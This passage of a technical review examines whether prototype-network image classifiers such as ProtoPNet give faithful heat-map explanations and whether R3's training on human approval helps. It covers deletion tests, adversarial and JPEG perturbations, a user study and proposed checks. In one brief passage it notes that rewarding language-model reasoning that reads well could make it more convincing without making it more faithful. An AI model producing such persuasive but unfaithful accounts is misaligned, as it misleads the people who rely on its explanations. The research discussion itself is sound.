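| ProtoPNet, ResNet-50 | 39.0% | 31.0% | 2.0% | 1.3% |
| ProtoTree, ResNet-50 | 98.0% | 76.5% | 35.4% | 0.5% |

(The similarity figures are averages over all the deletion steps, calculated from the published areas under the curves.)

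Deleting the pixels that ProtoTree's standard maps highlight barely affects the score, so those maps are mostly wrong. In them, more than a third of its prototypes appear to be on the background, but with PRP only one does. The differences are much smaller for ProtoPNet. Xu-Darme and colleagues think this is probably because they cropped ProtoPNet's photographs around the bird, which makes any map more likely to highlight the bird.

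Even so, about a third of the VGG-19 ProtoPNet's prototypes that appeared to be on the background were really on the bird. R3's raters would score such a prototype's heat maps low, and R3 might then replace it even though it was working properly. The networks in this test were less accurate than R3's, at 75.1% and 72.5%, so the exact share may be different for R3.

Xu-Darme and colleagues cite Gautam and colleagues, who found that ProtoPNet's imprecise maps can also hide the model's reliance on irrelevant marks such as watermarks.

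Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, tested the same weakness by changing the part of the photograph that the heat map does not highlight. They found the prototype that matched a test photograph most strongly and drew a box around the hottest 10% of its heat map. An algorithm then altered the pixels outside the box in 40 small steps, each chosen to weaken the match as much as possible. If the match depended only on what was inside the box, these changes would not affect it.

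In one example, it cut the prototype's similarity score by 75%, equivalent to a drop from 4.0 to 1.0. The benchmark also measures how far the box moves, how many prototypes of other species overtake the original one, and how much accuracy the classifier loses. Among four prototype networks, ProtoPNet did worst on every measure except box movement.

The algorithm searches for the worst possible change, so ordinary differences between backgrounds would probably do less damage. The result still matters for R3, because a merganser prototype can have a heat map on the duck's head and a score that depends partly on the water around it. Raters would give it a 5 and its activation precision would be high, but the classifier could still fail on a merganser standing on a lawn.

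### Noise and compression

Hoffmann and colleagues challenged ProtoPNet's central claim, that two patches the network finds similar also look similar to people. In their first experiment, they took a correctly classified bird and a prototype that matched it in a sensible place, such as the head. They then searched for a change to the photograph, too small for people to see, that would lower the match there and raise it somewhere absurd. No colour value could change by more than 8 steps out of 255.

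In their examples, the head prototype now matched the bird's stomach, sometimes more strongly than it had matched the head. The heat map had moved, but the network still named the right species for every altered photograph. However, someone has to craft this noise on purpose, and Hoffmann and colleagues don't find the result very surprising, since neural networks are known to be sensitive to such changes.

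Their second experiment is more worrying because the flaw it introduced could arise by accident. They picked half of the 200 bird species at random and saved all the training photographs of those species as JPEG files at 20% quality. A dataset could end up like this if its photographs came from different sources. The compression is hardly visible to people, but the trained network used it. When the researchers showed it test photographs of those species without the compression, the similarity scores dropped sharply and accuracy fell.

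R3 would probably not catch this fault, because ratings of heat maps can only correct mistakes of location. Compression affects the whole photograph, including the bird, so the heat map can cover the bird's head while the match depends on the JPEG artefacts there. Raters would approve of the heat map, the reward model would score it highly, and a mask would confirm that it was on the bird.

The evidence comes from one network for each of three underlying architectures, and the paper presents it mainly through selected examples. Hoffmann and colleagues call for caution but don't dispute that prototypes are generally useful. They also found that training on altered photographs makes ProtoPNets more robust but somewhat less accurate. They consider the problem more serious in medical imaging than with birds, because people are worse at noticing when an explanation of a scan makes no sense.

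### Whether people can use the explanations

An imperfect explanation could still help people decide when to trust a classifier. In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) tested this with 950 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, in 19 studies of 50 people each. Most participants had little experience with machine learning.

In one task, participants saw a single prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was right. In another, they saw explanations for four possible answers and picked the one they thought was correct. The researchers used bird photographs and hid the species names, so participants had to rely on the explanations. Besides ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, they tested Grad-CAM, a common method for computing saliency maps after a model has made its prediction, and BagNet, a classifier that adds up evidence from small regions of the photograph.

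| Explanation | Correct predictions believed | Wrong predictions believed | Correct answer picked from four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 71.2% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 45.6% |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 54.5% |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 33.8% |

(The last column covers photographs that the classifier got right. Guessing would give 25%.)

People were best at telling correct predictions from wrong ones when they saw ProtoPNet's explanations, but they still believed more than half of the wrong ones. If a ProtoPNet were right about 78 out of 100 photographs and people believed it at these rates, they would accept about 57 correct predictions and 12 wrong ones. About 83% of the predictions they accepted would be correct, compared with 78% if they accepted everything. They would also reject 21 correct predictions to catch 10 wrong ones.

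Kim and colleagues call this confirmation bias, because people who see an explanation tend to believe the prediction. On average, participants said they would switch to a classifier without explanations only if it was 6.2 percentage points more accurate for low-risk uses, or 10.9 points for high-risk uses. Part of what they valued may have been a feeling of understanding, since they rated their own understanding lower after they learned how they had done.

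*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) argues that *HIVE*'s questions are flawed for prototype networks because they ask people to put fine-grained ratings on vague concepts. The questions also hide the activation values and sort the prototypes by class, which isn't how many of these networks reach a decision. The missing values could well have made the task harder for participants. In the sparrow example from Chen and colleagues, the two heat maps alone don't show that one head prototype matched far more strongly than the other. But the values would mainly help people work out which species the network chose, and they can be high for the wrong species too.

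The objection to vague ratings also applies to the optional point in R3's rubric for a characteristic body part.

Nobody has reported running these tasks on a network trained with R3, and the result is hard to predict. R3 moves the prototypes of every species onto the bird, so explanations will look better for wrong predictions as well as correct ones. If both become equally convincing, people will be worse at catching mistakes. But people might find it easier to compare two birds' heads than to make sense of a patch of water.

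Two findings from *HIVE* suggest that better overlap with the bird isn't enough. For Grad-CAM, Kim and colleagues found almost no correlation between how well a heat map matched the object's location and how confident people were in the prediction. They also found that participants did slightly worse on everyday photographs when they could see the correct label, and suggest that the label may have led people to favour heat maps that covered the object. Raters using R3's rubric are also meant to favour such heat maps.

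The study also found no significant correlation between people's ratings of how similar two patches looked and ProtoPNet's own similarity scores. R3 doesn't address this gap. Its raters saw a heat map over a photograph but not the prototype that the network was matching, so they never judged whether the highlighted patch looked like the prototype.

Li and colleagues write that users could apply a trained reward model to other classifiers and make "a more informed decision on whether to trust the model output". The evidence doesn't support using the reward model to judge individual predictions, because it, like the raters, has no information about which species the classifier named.

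### Training for approval

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people can't judge whether an explanation is faithful. If they are right, training on people's approval should favour plausible explanations over accurate ones whenever the two differ.

The risk is greatest when the explanation is separate from the decision. In Teneggi and colleagues' method, the lists of claims could change completely without affecting any prediction, and the fidelity term doesn't measure whether the classifier used the claims.

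Saliency maps have a related weakness, even though they depend on the classifier's weights. In 2019, Heo, Joo and Moon fine-tuned standard image classifiers, including VGG-19 and ResNet-50, with an extra penalty based on their saliency maps. The maps changed radically while the networks stayed about as accurate. Training a classifier to produce saliency maps that people like could unintentionally have the same effect.

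A similar concern applies to language models that write out their reasoning before answering. Rewarding reasoning that reads well could make it more convincing without making it a more accurate account of how the model reached its answer.

There is a good defence of ProtoPNet against this argument, because its prototypes are part of the computation and projection ties each one to a real image patch. R3's results support this defence. The R2 step lowered accuracy sharply, whereas a purely cosmetic change to the heat maps would not have changed accuracy.

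The defence covers only part of the network, though. The convolutional layers turn the photograph into patches, and the accuracy loss trains them to keep any information that helps classification. After R3 moves a merganser prototype from the water to the head, retraining adjusts these layers, which can learn to include information about the surrounding water in the patch that covers the head. The heat map would then stay on the head and accuracy would recover, but the classifier would still rely on water.

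There is no direct evidence that this happens in R3, but experiments by Sacha and colleagues show that ProtoPNets can carry this kind of outside information. We can't tell from the published accuracy figures whether it happens in R3, because most of the test photographs also show ducks on water.

R3 is still much safer than training a separate explainer on approval. The main danger is that people will treat a heat map that highlights the bird as proof that the classifier uses only the bird.

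### Adding checks on the model

Some of these problems have fairly direct remedies. Sacha and colleagues add a penalty that trains a network to match prototypes using only the highlighted area. The network computes a prototype's heat map for each training photograph, then computes it again with everything outside the hottest area masked. The penalty is the difference between the two heat maps. If the match depended on the water around the head, masking the water changes the heat map, and the penalty trains the network not to rely on the water. The researchers also covered random rectangles in half of the training photographs with grey or noise.

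The penalty and the masking worked best together. Every type of network tested became more robust, ProtoPNet most of all, and the predictions became more stable. The second pass adds about 40% to the training time. R3's retraining takes about three hours, so the penalty would add a little over an hour to the step where the network can most easily go back to using the background.

Another remedy is to take the preferences from the model itself, as *RewardExplainer* does for language reward models. Its explainer describes the feature that made one answer score higher than another, such as breaking a solution into ordered steps.

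The method tests each description by having another language model edit both answers. The model adds the described feature to the lower-scoring answer and removes it from the higher-scoring one, keeping everything else as similar as possible. If the description is right, the lower score should rise and the higher score should fall. Descriptions that pass both tests become the preferred examples for DPO, and the rest become the rejected ones.

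The table shows how often descriptions passed the tests for one reward model, FsfairX, with explainers built on the language model Qwen3-4B. The figures cover three descriptions for each of 300 pairs of answers that were not in the explainers' training data.

| Explainer | Adding the feature raised the score | Removing it lowered the score | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no special training | 45.64% | 43.51% | 35.57% |
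| Trained on GPT-4o's descriptions | 45.00% | 42.46% | 32.33% |
| Then trained with DPO on the test results | 65.33% | 58.55% | 48.44% |

Imitating GPT-4o's descriptions made the explainer about as good as GPT-4o. Training on the test results then raised the share of descriptions that passed both tests by half. More than half still failed at least one test, so the method improves faithfulness but doesn't guarantee it.

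This evaluation is also partly circular, because the explainer learns from the same kind of test that measures it. The circularity matters less here than in R3, because passing the test requires the reward model to react as the description predicts, so an explainer that gets better at passing is usually getting better at describing the reward model. The main loophole is that a rewrite may change more than the feature in question. The researchers used different language models for the rewrites in training and in evaluation, which makes it harder for the explainer to benefit from patterns in one model's rewrites.

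The same idea could work for heat maps. Suppose two merganser prototypes both have heat maps on the duck's head, with the same rating and a similarity of 4.0.

| Change to the photograph | Prototype A | Prototype B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Blur the head | 0.8 | 3.5 |
| Replace the water | 3.9 | 1.2 |

Raters can't distinguish the two, but the edits show that B mostly responds to the water. R3's reselection step could require a new prototype to pass this test as well as reach the reward threshold. Stradiotti and colleagues already require both faithfulness and human approval, though only for tabular data.

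The edits could also expose the reward model's biases. *RewardExplainer* found that one language reward model seemed to favour padded answers, polished wording and precise-sounding uncertainty. The researchers then added such features to worse answers and retrained the reward model to prefer the better answers. Its score on a benchmark for this kind of exploitation rose from 70.22 to 78.70, compared with 76.22 after training on the same amount of ordinary preference data. Its score on a general test fell slightly, from 63.51 to 62.18. Researchers could test R3 in a similar way by enlarging a heat map or sharpening its edges and checking whether the reward rises when it shouldn't.

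### Choosing an independent test

If a faithfulness test becomes part of the training, researchers need a different one to measure the result. Schlinge and colleagues published a Python library of existing and new measures for prototype networks and used it on four datasets. Anyone with an R3 network could apply it before and after the update without collecting new ratings.

However, different tests suit different questions. In *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026) point out that "why a husky?" and "why a husky and not a shih-tzu?" can need different heat maps. One of their tests deletes the area that supposedly makes the network prefer one label to another, in steps from 10% to 90% of the photograph, and measures how far the second label overtakes the first.

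A heat map that highlights a sparrow's head is a sensible explanation for the label "sparrow," but it may not explain why the network chose clay-colored sparrow over Brewer's sparrow. R3's rubric doesn't include a comparison between species, except perhaps through the optional point for a characteristic part.

The tests can also be unreliable. Deleting pixels produces photographs unlike any the network trained on, so the score may drop because the picture is strange. Xu-Darme and colleagues deleted at most 2% of each photograph for this reason. Elisha and colleagues blacked out up to 90%, though they report similar trends when they blurred the pixels or replaced them with noise.

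Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024), in *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, avoid deletion by arranging four photographs in a square, two of the target class and two of other classes. A good saliency map for the target class should highlight only the two target-class photographs. If 6 units of positive importance fall on them and 2 on the others, the precision is 6/8, or 75%. The method needs no outlines or raters, but it wouldn't detect R3's main problem. A heat map on the water in a merganser photograph would count as correct, because the whole photograph has the right label.

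Fresz and colleagues also propose testing the measures themselves. For example, they check whether a measure ranks saliency methods in the same order from one photograph to the next. A measure whose ranking keeps changing can't show which method is best. User studies can also be unreliable, since people tend to overestimate how well they understand a model.

Formal proofs can replace some of this testing. Recent methods search for the smallest sets of prototypes that guarantee a ProtoPNet's prediction. *Beyond $L_2$* (2026) extends this approach from ordinary distances to other measures of similarity, so it works with many newer prototype networks. Such a guarantee would make R3's explanations shorter and more complete. But it concerns the prototypes' similarity scores, so it wouldn't show whether a head prototype also responds to water.

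The most direct test of whether R3 helps people is to repeat the *HIVE* tasks with an ordinary ProtoPNet and its R3 version, and compare how much more often people believe correct predictions than wrong ones. For the ordinary ProtoPNet, that gap was 19.6 points. If R3 makes people believe both kinds of prediction more often, the gap could shrink even as the ratings go up.

Such a study wouldn't cost much. Kim and colleagues paid $12 an hour, and their ProtoPNet studies took 13.6 minutes per person, so a group of 50 would cost about $136. However, people varied so much that comparing two groups of 50 could reliably detect only a change in the gap of about 17 points or more. Two groups of 200 could detect a change of about 9 points and would cost roughly $1,100 in total.
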